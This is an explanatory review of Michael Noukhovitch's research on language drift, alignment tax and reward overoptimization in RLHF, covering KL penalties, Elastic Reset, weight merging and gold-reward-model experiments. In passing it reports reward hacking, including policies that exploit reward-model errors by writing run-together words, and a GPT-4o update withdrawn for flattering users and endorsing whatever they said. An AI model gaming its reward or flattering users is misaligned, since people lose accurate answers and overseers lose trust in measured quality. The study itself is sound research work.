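# Michael Noukhovitch on the alignment tax, drift and overoptimization in RLHF

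## Background and the first work on language drift, to 2022

Michael Noukhovitch is a reinforcement learning researcher and PhD candidate at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, supervised by Aaron Courville. Noukhovitch's earlier papers were on emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop a shared code when a task requires them to exchange information.

Since 2022 Noukhovitch and co-authors have worked on a problem in training chatbots. Developers improve a language model by rewarding answers that score well on a learned measure of quality. As the score rises, the model may lose fluency or other abilities, or settle on bad answers that score well.

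### From human comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that already writes passable text. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because for any prompt x it gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) set out the procedure in three steps, using summaries of Reddit posts. First, the researchers sampled several summaries of each post and had labellers choose the better of two. Second, they trained another network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Third, they trained the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. For this they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of high-scoring answers in small steps.

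The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log-odds that a labeller prefers the first, so an answer half a point ahead should win about 62% of the time. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this method to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The policy does not maximize the reward model's score r alone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already subtracted a charge for moving away from the starting model, and the summarization work kept it:

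R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they assign the same probabilities.

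Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same objective and explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

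Suppose β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. One answer scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of 10, meaning that the policy produces it about 22,000 times as often as the reference model would. After the penalty, its reward is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Another answer scores 1.5 and has a log-ratio of 2, meaning about seven times as often, so its reward is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Training therefore favours the second answer, although the reward model gives the first a higher score.

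How far does this go? Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the policy that maximizes the penalized reward:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. They read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. At this optimum every answer has the same net reward, so in the example the first answer's log-ratio should exceed the second's by (2.0 − 1.5)/0.1 = 5. It exceeds it by 8, and training takes the excess back.

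The formula also shows that the penalty cannot separate true quality from error in the learned score. If the score is r = q + e, where q is true quality and e is error, the weight on each answer becomes exp(q/β) · exp(e/β). With β = 0.1, an extra half point of either multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 150. With β = 0.05, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Only the reference model, π₀, counteracts the error. At β = 0.1, an answer with probability e⁻⁵⁰ under π₀ needs five points of error to cancel that handicap. The penalty is therefore good at keeping out gibberish, but much less useful against an error that favours answers the reference model readily produces, such as long ones.

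### Four names for the damage, and two causes

Researchers use several overlapping terms for what goes wrong. *Drift*, the broadest, means any movement of the policy away from its starting model. Researchers can measure it by KL divergence, by perplexity (how improbable the policy's text is under a fixed language model) or, in translation, by a fall in translation quality. The older term *language drift* comes from work on dialogue agents. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, by Lu, Singhal and colleagues, describes agents that slowly lose the syntax and meaning of human language because they train only to complete a task.

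The *alignment tax* is the ability a model loses on other tasks when it is aligned. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the reference model's average score on benchmarks unrelated to the alignment data, minus the trained policy's average score on the same benchmarks. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) credits the idea to three papers. The earliest is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), but it found that modest interventions such as prompting did not compromise the performance of large models.

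Another of the three, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), did find a loss in performance. Ouyang and colleagues tracked a 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. The scores started above the GPT-3 baseline and fell slightly below it as training went on, even though the updates included ordinary pretraining text.

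The tax varies by task and does not always occur. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the KL penalty was enough to counter it on common sense and reading comprehension but not on code or mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than their base models do.

*Overoptimization* is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy reward (any measurable stand-in for what one wants) keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized model scores higher on new examples too, but the score no longer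 tracks user satisfaction. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they told it. The model had done well on offline benchmarks, and users had preferred it in comparison tests.

*Reward hacking* is the narrower case in which the policy gains reward by exploiting a particular error in the proxy instead of doing the task. Many papers use the last two terms interchangeably. The abstract of Noukhovitch's 2023 paper on the Elastic Reset method, reprinted on Mila's *Michael Noukhovitch* page, treats reward hacking, alignment tax and language drift as names for a single phenomenon.

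That merger obscures the different causes of the damage. Some of it comes from error in the proxy, which a better reward model would remove, but some would occur even under a flawless reward. Korbak and colleagues give loss of variety as an example. Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the best answer, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

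Forgetting happens in a similar way. A perfect score for summaries doesn't measure arithmetic ability, but both abilities depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one can damage the other unnoticed. The KL penalty protects against this only indirectly, because the trainer computes it on the training prompts. That may be part of why the Qwen team still needed pretraining data to preserve the model's coding and math abilities.

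### Measuring overoptimization

In October 2022, three OpenAI researchers made the first kind of damage measurable in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Detecting when a proxy reward diverges from the true reward requires a measure of the true reward, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. The researchers therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained the policy against a proxy and used the gold score only to evaluate the result.

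They optimized against the proxy with PPO, mostly without the KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

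The second formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peaks were higher and came at a larger d. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimize sooner than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

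Gao and colleagues show that the simplest kind of error would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, some of the optimization only selects for favorable noise, but the gold score still rises with the proxy. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data but stop being better at lengths it never contained.

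Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty matters most for what followed. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier along the same curve, as stopping the run early would have done. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it in only one setting, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Still, it cast some doubt on the KL penalty, the standard remedy for overoptimization. They also caution against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither score.

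Later work has supported the curve. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), fitted the same formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic fit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and explained the early rise. The best of n draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations, and selecting it produces a KL of about log n, so the gain grows as the square root of the KL. They also prove that the amount of preference data caps the gain, and that this cap grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants,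 going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the cap by about 40%, and increasing the KL beyond it risks overoptimization.

### The Translation Game

*Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, which Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues wrote for a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, proposes a KL penalty against language drift. They studied drift in a game that Lee, Cho and Kiela had introduced in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), and they used neither a reward model nor human feedback.

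The Translation Game has two players, both neural networks. The sender translates French into English, and the receiver translates that English into German. Both first learn from ordinary translated text. Then they train together on image captions for which they get only the French and the correct German. The receiver learns by comparing its output with the correct German. The sender cannot learn this way, because gradients do not pass through a choice of discrete words, so it uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The sender samples English translations, scores each by how well the receiver's German matches the correct German, and makes those that score above a running average more probable.

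Nothing in this second stage requires the text in the middle to remain English. If the pair do better with a private code, they are free to adopt one. The experimenters hold back the true English captions and use them to measure the sender's drift as a fall in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The BLEU of the final German measures success at the task. No learned judge stands between the players and the correct German, so whatever happens to the English is a clean case of the second cause: damage without any error in a reward model. (One could also call the reward incomplete, since the experimenters want English as well as German. Where the line falls depends on what one counts as the goal.)

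Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that language drift is "a problem of noisy optimization." They think the sender drifts from English largely because REINFORCE's estimates are erratic, and that the remedy is to steady the updates. They added a KL penalty towards an exponential moving average (EMA) of the sender's own weights, in which recent weights count most, rather than towards the frozen starting model. After each step the averaged weights θ̄ become (1 − η)θ + ηθ̄, where θ are the current weights and η, close to one, sets how slowly the average changes.

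Replacing the frozen reference model with a moving average changes what the penalty measures. A penalty towards a frozen model depends on how far the policy has moved, and it persists for as long as the policy stays away. With a moving average, the penalty depends on how fast the policy is moving, and it disappears if the sender settles anywhere, because the average catches up. The method can therefore stop a sender from drifting by accident, but it should only slow the departure when the reward steadily pulls the sender away from English. Gao and colleagues had noticed a similar difference between the two kinds of penalty. PPO's implicit penalty towards a recent version of the policy seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty towards the initial policy, and they did not know why.

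The main results, averaged over five runs of 40,000 steps each, were these:

| Method | French→English BLEU | French→English→German BLEU | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 32.6 | 18.0 | – |
| Sender frozen | 32.6 | 25.1 | +7.1 |
| REINFORCE alone | 30.0 | 30.3 | +9.7 |
| Plus a reward for probable English | 31.5 | 30.2 | +11.1 |
| Plus rehearsal of the pretraining task | 32.9 | 28.5 | +10.8 |
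| Seeded Iterated Learning | 27.7 | 24.3 | +1.4 |
| Plus KL penalty towards the EMA | 32.6 | 29.8 | +11.8 |

The EMA penalty kept English at its starting level and scored half a point lower on German than REINFORCE alone. It had the highest combined score, and it came first again in a second set of runs that used Transformers instead of the older LSTMs. But it led the next method by only 0.7 points, and the table reports each rival at a single strength of its auxiliary term. According to the paper, tuning this strength trades drift directly against task performance, so a different setting might have closed the gap. A more serious omission is that the comparison has no KL penalty towards the frozen pretrained sender, which is the standard form in RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that a moving reference works in this game, but not whether it works better than a fixed one.

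Noukhovitch and colleagues also claim that earlier work overstated the problem. In Lee, Cho and Kiela's experiments, REINFORCE alone lowered the sender's English score by 14.8 points, and Lu and colleagues saw a drop of 14.9 with a similar baseline. Noukhovitch and colleagues saw a drop of 2.6. They list several differences, including better pretrained models and a different order of text preprocessing, but the explanation they favour is when training stopped. Earlier studies trained every method for the same number of updates, and the German score levelled off well before the end while the English score kept falling, so anyone who cared about both would have stopped sooner.

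This is plausible and similar to what Gao and colleagues found about the KL penalty and early stopping, but it remains a hypothesis because the paper does not rerun the old setup with an earlier stop. The authors also chose learning rates so that every method would peak near 40,000 steps, and they computed BLEU differently from earlier work, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the results support the view that severe drift is not a fixed property of the game.

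Seeded Iterated Learning was the strongest earlier remedy. The players train on the game for a while as teachers, then new students learn to imitate them and become the next teachers. Imitation is meant to pass on the useful part of what the teachers learned and filter out the drift. Lu and colleagues had reported a gain of 12.6 points in German with no loss of English. In the 2022 replication, the method lost 4.9 points of English and did worse at German than leaving the sender frozen. Courville and Florian Strub are authors of both papers, and the replication team worked with Lu and colleagues for many months, but they could not reproduce the method's basic premise, that a student can outperform the teacher it imitates.

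Noukhovitch and colleagues also questioned the usual measure of drift, which tests the sender. That makes sense if the sender will later talk to people, but a developer may want the receiver instead, for example as a booking system that takes a request in plain English and reserves a flight. They proposed measuring *receiver drift*, a loss in the ability to understand real English, by giving the receiver true English captions and scoring its German translations. Hardly any method showed such a loss. REINFORCE alone, with nothing added to prevent drift, did as well as their EMA penalty, and both beat the frozen sender. They took these results as encouragement for training dialogue systems end to end.

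## 2023: the reward–drift curve and Elastic Reset

If earlier studies exaggerated language drift by training for too long, their rankings of the remedies may also be wrong. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (NeurIPS 2023), Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that the usual final scores are a poor way to compare methods. They also propose Elastic Reset, an algorithm that periodically moves the policy back towards an earlier state.

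### Comparing whole runs instead of end points

A results table usually gives each method's reward and drift at the end of training, but the experimenter chooses when to stop. Suppose method A finishes with a reward of 0.60 and a perplexity of 33.5, and method B finishes with 0.57 and 33.0. Neither is better on both measures. But if A's perplexity was only 32.8 when its reward reached 0.57, then A was the better method and was just trained for longer.

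The paper therefore measures the policy at intervals throughout training and plots reward against drift in what it calls a Pareto Frontier Graph. One method beats another if its curve shows more reward at the same drift. Where two curves cross, the choice depends on how much drift a developer will accept.

Others have compared methods on two axes. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) also plot KL against reward in *WARP*. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* ranks methods by the best balance each achieves between alignment gain and forgetting.

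The curve removes one arbitrary choice, but it is only as reliable as the measures on its axes. On a plot of proxy reward against KL, the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested would have looked like a clear improvement, although it did not improve the gold score. A method with a better reward–drift curve therefore gains more measured reward for the same amount of drift, but may not improve quality. The curve also has no time axis, so a method that takes ten times as long can look just as good.

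### How Elastic Reset works

The algorithm keeps three sets of weights: the policy θ, an exponential moving average θ̄ of the policy, and the initial model θ₀. The policy trains as usual. After each step, the average is updated to ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ, as in 2022.

Every n steps, the algorithm replaces the policy with the average and then replaces the average with the initial model. Training resumes from there.

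In the 2022 method, the average was the reference model for a KL penalty. Elastic Reset does not use it in the reward and leaves the training objective unchanged. The resets mainly require extra storage, because neither the average nor the initial model has to generate or score text for them.

A plain reset to θ₀ would remove both the drift and the learning. Resetting to the average is a compromise that keeps some of what the policy learned, so the reward recovers quickly after each reset. The algorithm also does not reset the value function, which predicts how much reward an answer will earn. PPO reinforces answers that do better than predicted. After a reset, an earlier policy trains with a later and presumably more accurate value function. Noukhovitch and colleagues credit the method's success to this better value function and to smoother optimization.

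Keeping the value function cannot be the whole explanation, because Elastic Reset's largest gain came in the Translation Game, where the sender has no value function.

### How much of the initial model survives

Does a reset bring the policy back towards its starting point, or does it only smooth out the last few steps? The answer depends on the number of updates between resets. The following calculation is not from the paper. If the average starts at θ₀, then after n updates it equals

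θ̄ₙ = ηⁿθ₀ + (1 − η) Σ ηⁿ⁻ᵏθₖ

where the sum runs over the policy's weights θₖ after each update k from 1 to n. The initial model's share is ηⁿ. With η = 0.995, it falls to a half after 138 updates and to 0.27 after 260. After 20,000 it is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

If the weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, then after 260 updates with η = 0.995 the average would trail the policy by 145 updates, and a reset would undo 56% of the movement. The lag would never exceed 199 updates, so a reset after 20,000 updates would undo only 1%.

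The algorithm's effect therefore depends on the number of updates between resets. With a few hundred, each reset mixes the trained policy with the initial model, and returning the average to θ₀ makes the next reset do the same. With tens of thousands, the weight of θ₀ in the average becomes negligible long before the next reset. The policy then returns to a smoothed version of its recent parameters, which removes jitter but hardly any steady movement. For the initial model to matter over so long an interval, η would have to be much closer to one.

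### Results in three settings

The experiments cover a small translation task, a mid-sized imitation of RLHF and a chatbot. In the second, a language model continues film reviews from IMDB and earns reward for positive sentiment. The third, StackLLaMA, trains the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the alignment tax on StackLLaMA with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems marked automatically by running tests. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems a model solves in a single attempt.

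| Setting and method | Reward or task score | Drift or alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation Game** | German BLEU | English BLEU (higher is better) |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| **IMDB** | Sentiment | Perplexity (lower is better) |
| PPO | 0.611 − 0.015 = 0.596 | 33.45 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 |
| **StackLLaMA** | | HumanEval pass@1 (higher is better) |
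| Before reinforcement learning | – | 11.0 |
| PPO | – | 7.8 |
| Elastic Reset | – | 11.0 |

Elastic Reset's strongest result is in translation, where it scored 0.3 points lower than REINFORCE in German but 6.7 points higher in English. The experiment also tested the standard KL penalty towards the initial model, which the 2022 comparison had left out. With that penalty, the English score was only 1.2 points higher than REINFORCE's.

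An ablation (a test with one component removed) complicates the explanation. When the team reset the policy to its average but did not return the average to the initial model, the result was nearly as good, as the calculation above predicts for a game that takes tens of thousands of steps. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging, which fits the 2022 argument that noisy updates cause much of the drift. Training normally and keeping the averaged weights at the end might therefore be a simpler alternative.

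On IMDB, the differences are too small to support the abstract's statement that Elastic Reset "outperforms all baselines". It led PPO by 0.015 in sentiment and 0.13 in perplexity, both within the error bars, so the fairest reading is a tie.

The StackLLaMA result is the most relevant to chatbots. PPO lost 3.2 points on HumanEval, while Elastic Reset lost none. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) still measures the alignment tax with this kind of before-and-after difference.

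But 3.2 points on a 164-problem benchmark is about five problems. If the problems were a random sample, a score of 11% would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because every model attempted the same problems, but one small benchmark is weak evidence of a model's general abilities. The paper also reports an "alignment bonus", meaning the model ended up better at coding than it began. The bonus is 0.3 points of pass@10 (the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts), or about half a problem, which is too small to be meaningful.

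There is also a mundane explanation for the recovery on HumanEval. If resets came only a few hundred updates apart, each one moved the policy much of the way back to weights that had scored 11.0. That would still be useful if the policy kept the reward it had gained. It is harder to say whether the policy kept any real improvement, because the reward on the curve in the IMDB and StackLLaMA experiments came from the reward model used to train the policy, or from a closely related one, as the paper acknowledges.

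### The case against the KL penalty

Noukhovitch and colleagues present Elastic Reset as an alternative to the KL penalty, but one of their own ablations weakens the case for it. Larger KL coefficients improved PPO's reward–drift curve, though they slowed training.

This counts in the penalty's favour by the paper's own standard. The paper compares whole curves because the stopping point is arbitrary, and a slow run with a good curve only needs more time. The paper can still claim that Elastic Reset is faster, since it reaches a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. That matters to anyone paying for the computation, but it is a narrower claim than that the penalty gives a bad trade-off between reward and drift.

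Slow training can also hide a limit on the reward. Korbak and colleagues' formula shows that each fixed β has a best policy, whose reward is limited however long training lasts. Ramé and colleagues saw what looks like this limit in the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. With a frozen reference model, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and about −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without any penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the KL reached 200 within about a thousand steps.

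They did better with a penalty that kept the policy close to its own moving average, which is essentially Noukhovitch's 2022 idea. At low KL, the weaker penalty towards the frozen model could match it, but the moving average reached higher rewards. They explain that the penalty loosens automatically as the average moves away from the starting point. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a moving average as the reference model in reinforcement learning for language models.

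### Going part of the way back

WARP also separates two operations that Elastic Reset combines. Its average moves by 1% at each step, so after 9,000 steps it retains practically nothing of the initial weights. The return to the start is therefore a step of its own. The researchers train several policies independently, merge their weights, and then interpolate between the merged model and the initial one:

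θ_new = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ_merged

They usually set λ to 0.3, so the new model keeps only 30% of the change, and they start the next round of training from that model. They count an earlier method that restarts from its moving average, evidently Elastic Reset, among the work most similar to theirs.

Interpolation reduced KL proportionally more than it reduced reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives a standard approximation that suggests why. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is a matrix describing how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. KL therefore grows with the square of the change. If reward grew in proportion to the change, keeping 30% of the change would keep 30% of the extra reward but only 9% of the KL.

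This alone does not make merging better than stopping early. If training followed a straight line, an early checkpoint would have the same weights as the interpolated model. But Ramé and colleagues found that their interpolated models lay above the curves traced during training. Training must therefore deviate from a straight line, and merging must remove some of that deviation, which is the noise explanation again, now in a much larger model.

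They had no independent check on the reward axis either. Their reward model was the largest available to them, so they could not use a larger one as a proxy for human preference, and they state that it is accurate only at low KL. They therefore used other tests. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, judges preferred the policy from the third round to the open model Mixtral 8x7B by 0.18, compared with 0.07 for a policy trained with the moving-average penalty alone. Two further rounds brought no improvement. The policy also scored 66.8 on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, where Google's own release of the same model scored 55.6. This compares two differently trained chatbots, so it does not measure how much ability either lost through alignment.

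Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blend the weights of a published base model with those of its published instruction-tuned version. This requires no further training and no graphics processor. The "alignment" here is everything the developer did after pretraining, so their results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

They also widen the alignment tax to include calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, instruction tuning raised Gemma 3 models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy. These are some of their results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 the instruction-tuned one:

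| λ | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics (MATH) | Avoiding toxic text (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned one, so the trade-off does ease in this sense. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the Gemma family, the accuracy gain over the instruction-tuned parent grew with model size, to more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion parameters.

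The other columns show that blending can reduce instruction following and safety. At λ = 0.4, the model loses nearly half its score for following instructions, a major purpose of instruction tuning. At λ = 0.9, it keeps almost all of that score and is still slightly more knowledgeable and better calibrated than the instruction-tuned model, but its safety score falls by 28 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score fell by almost 25 points at the same setting.

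Hu and colleagues answer that a merged model adds no new danger because the base model is already public. This is a fair reply about misuse, but a company choosing a chatbot for its customers would compare the merged model with the instruction-tuned one. Hu and colleagues themselves call for thorough safety tests before anyone deploys a merged model.

Merging is also an imprecise way to reach a chosen compromise. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) tests it on a different trade-off, between helpfulness and harmlessness, by blending models trained with different weights on the two goals. On average, the blends came closer to directly trained models than the best available unmerged model did, with a combined gap of 1.14 against 1.69. But with 90% of the weight on helpfulness, the blend achieved much less reward than direct training did.

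## 2024 to mid-2025: testing overoptimization against a gold reward model

The 2023 experiments on film reviews and technical answers had no independent check on the reward, but Noukhovitch's next two RLHF papers use a separate judge.

### An open reproduction and two failed runs

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used Pythia, a family of open language models, to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each, and documented more than 20 implementation details. Noukhovitch helped check early design choices and led the analysis of the reward models' calibration.

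Quality improved with size. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs went wrong, ending at a KL of around 50 and 85. They scored higher than the other runs on the training objective, which is the reward minus the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

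A KL penalty should work best against garbled text like this, which the reference model almost never writes. With β = 0.05, a KL of 85 lowers the reward by 4.25 points. Reward-model scores are log-odds, so a 4.25-point difference corresponds to a predicted preference of about 70 to 1. The reward model's error on the garbled text was large enough to outweigh this penalty.

The small reward model was a poor guide in other ways too. On held-out comparisons, the 1-, 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models matched the human choice 63%, 67% and 69% of the time. They agreed with GPT-3.5, the eventual judge, on about 40%, 73% and 77% of pairs, so the smallest disagreed with it more often than not. That alone would lower the win rate of any policy trained on the smallest model, although the run-together words were a real fault. The experiments also scaled the policy and reward model together,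 so the results cannot show which of the two was too small.

The calibration analysis found that a larger gap between two scores means a more reliable prediction, but the predicted probabilities were still miscalibrated. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the validation data is more varied. It compares 241 different pairs of policies, while the training data has 47. Reinforcement learning creates a similar difficulty because it keeps producing answers from a policy that the reward model has never seen.

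They also found that GPT-3.5's preference for the trained policies rose with summary length. This could be because GPT-3.5 favors long summaries regardless of quality or because longer summaries are better, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. When they compared summaries of similar relative length, the policies trained with PPO still beat those trained only to imitate human summaries.

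### Setting up the gold model

RLHF normally alternates between generating answers and learning from them, which leaves some hardware idle. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran both steps at once on separate processors. This made training about 25% faster for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 38% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

The drawback is that the policy learns off-policy, from answers that an earlier version of it generated. Noukhovitch proposed the idea, led the project and ran the summarization experiments. Noukhovitch also gave five talks on it between November 2024 and June 2025, the first to a safety reading group at the University of Toronto.

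To test whether stale answers worsen drift or overoptimization, the team adopted Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model from the 2024 reproduction as the gold model and relabelled the summarization comparisons with it. They then trained a 410-million-parameter reward model on the new labels and used it to train a policy of the same size for 256 steps, or about 131,000 summaries. They measured success by the gold win rate, the share of posts for which the gold model scored the policy's summary above the human-written one. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's gold win rate was 25%.

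The design exposes only the errors in the small reward model that the gold model does not share. Both are Pythia models trained on the same posts. If both overrate long or confident summaries, the gold win rate will rise as the policy learns to write them. The gold model also only roughly approximates human preferences, since it agrees with human choices 69% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a policy optimized against a weaker reward model scores under a stronger one, but weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

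### Perplexity as a measure of drift

The team measured drift by the starting model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, as an approximation to KL. This misses something. For a single prompt, the log-perplexity of a whole answer is the average of −log π₀(y|x) over answers drawn from the policy π. Adding and subtracting log π(y|x) splits it in two:

E[−log π₀(y|x)] = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + E[−log π(y|x)] = KL(π‖π₀) + H(π)

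H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Perplexity per token comes from dividing this sum by the number of tokens and taking the exponential.

Suppose a policy starts with an entropy of 1.0 per token and no KL, and later has an entropy of 0.7 and a KL of 0.3. The log-perplexity is 1.0 both times, so the policy appears not to have moved, although its KL over a 50-token summary is now 15. A policy that always gave the starting model's most probable summary would appear even closer to the starting model than the starting model's own samples do.

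Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy, so the measure is worst at detecting loss of variety, one of the harms the KL penalty is meant to prevent. It can also distort comparisons between methods, because a method that loses entropy faster appears closer to the initial model than it is. The policy's probabilities are available during training, so subtracting the entropy would take little extra computation.

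The absolute values are also hard to interpret. The starting models already score about 1.07, which would mean they typically give each token a probability of 93%. That is implausibly high for freely written summaries, so the average probably includes tokens outside the summary. The numbers are best used for comparing runs within the paper.

### Stale data and the curve

To control staleness, the researchers had the policy generate N mini-batches at a time and then made one update on each. The first update used fresh answers, and the last used answers from a policy N − 1 updates old. They varied N from 1 to 64.

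With PPO, staler data gave a lower gold win rate. The win rates for N = 1 and N = 2 were nearly the same, and the decline after that was roughly logarithmic. When Noukhovitch and his colleagues plotted win rate against perplexity, as in the reward–drift curves of 2023, the results for every value of N fell on about the same curve. Stale data slowed the policy's progress along the curve but didn't change how much it drifted for a given gain in win rate. Gao and colleagues had found a similar effect with the KL penalty.

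This is reassuring about moderate staleness. But the freshest run went furthest and also had the highest gold win rate, so the runs seem to have stopped while that rate was still rising. They therefore provide little evidence on whether stale data would make the later fall start sooner.

The choice of training loss mattered more. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranged, the formula says that an answer's reward equals β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The policy's own log-ratio can therefore serve as a score, and training can fit it directly to comparisons. Online DPO draws two new answers from the policy, has a reward model pick the better one, y⁺, over the worse one, y⁻, and maximizes

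log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

where σ turns log-odds into a probability.

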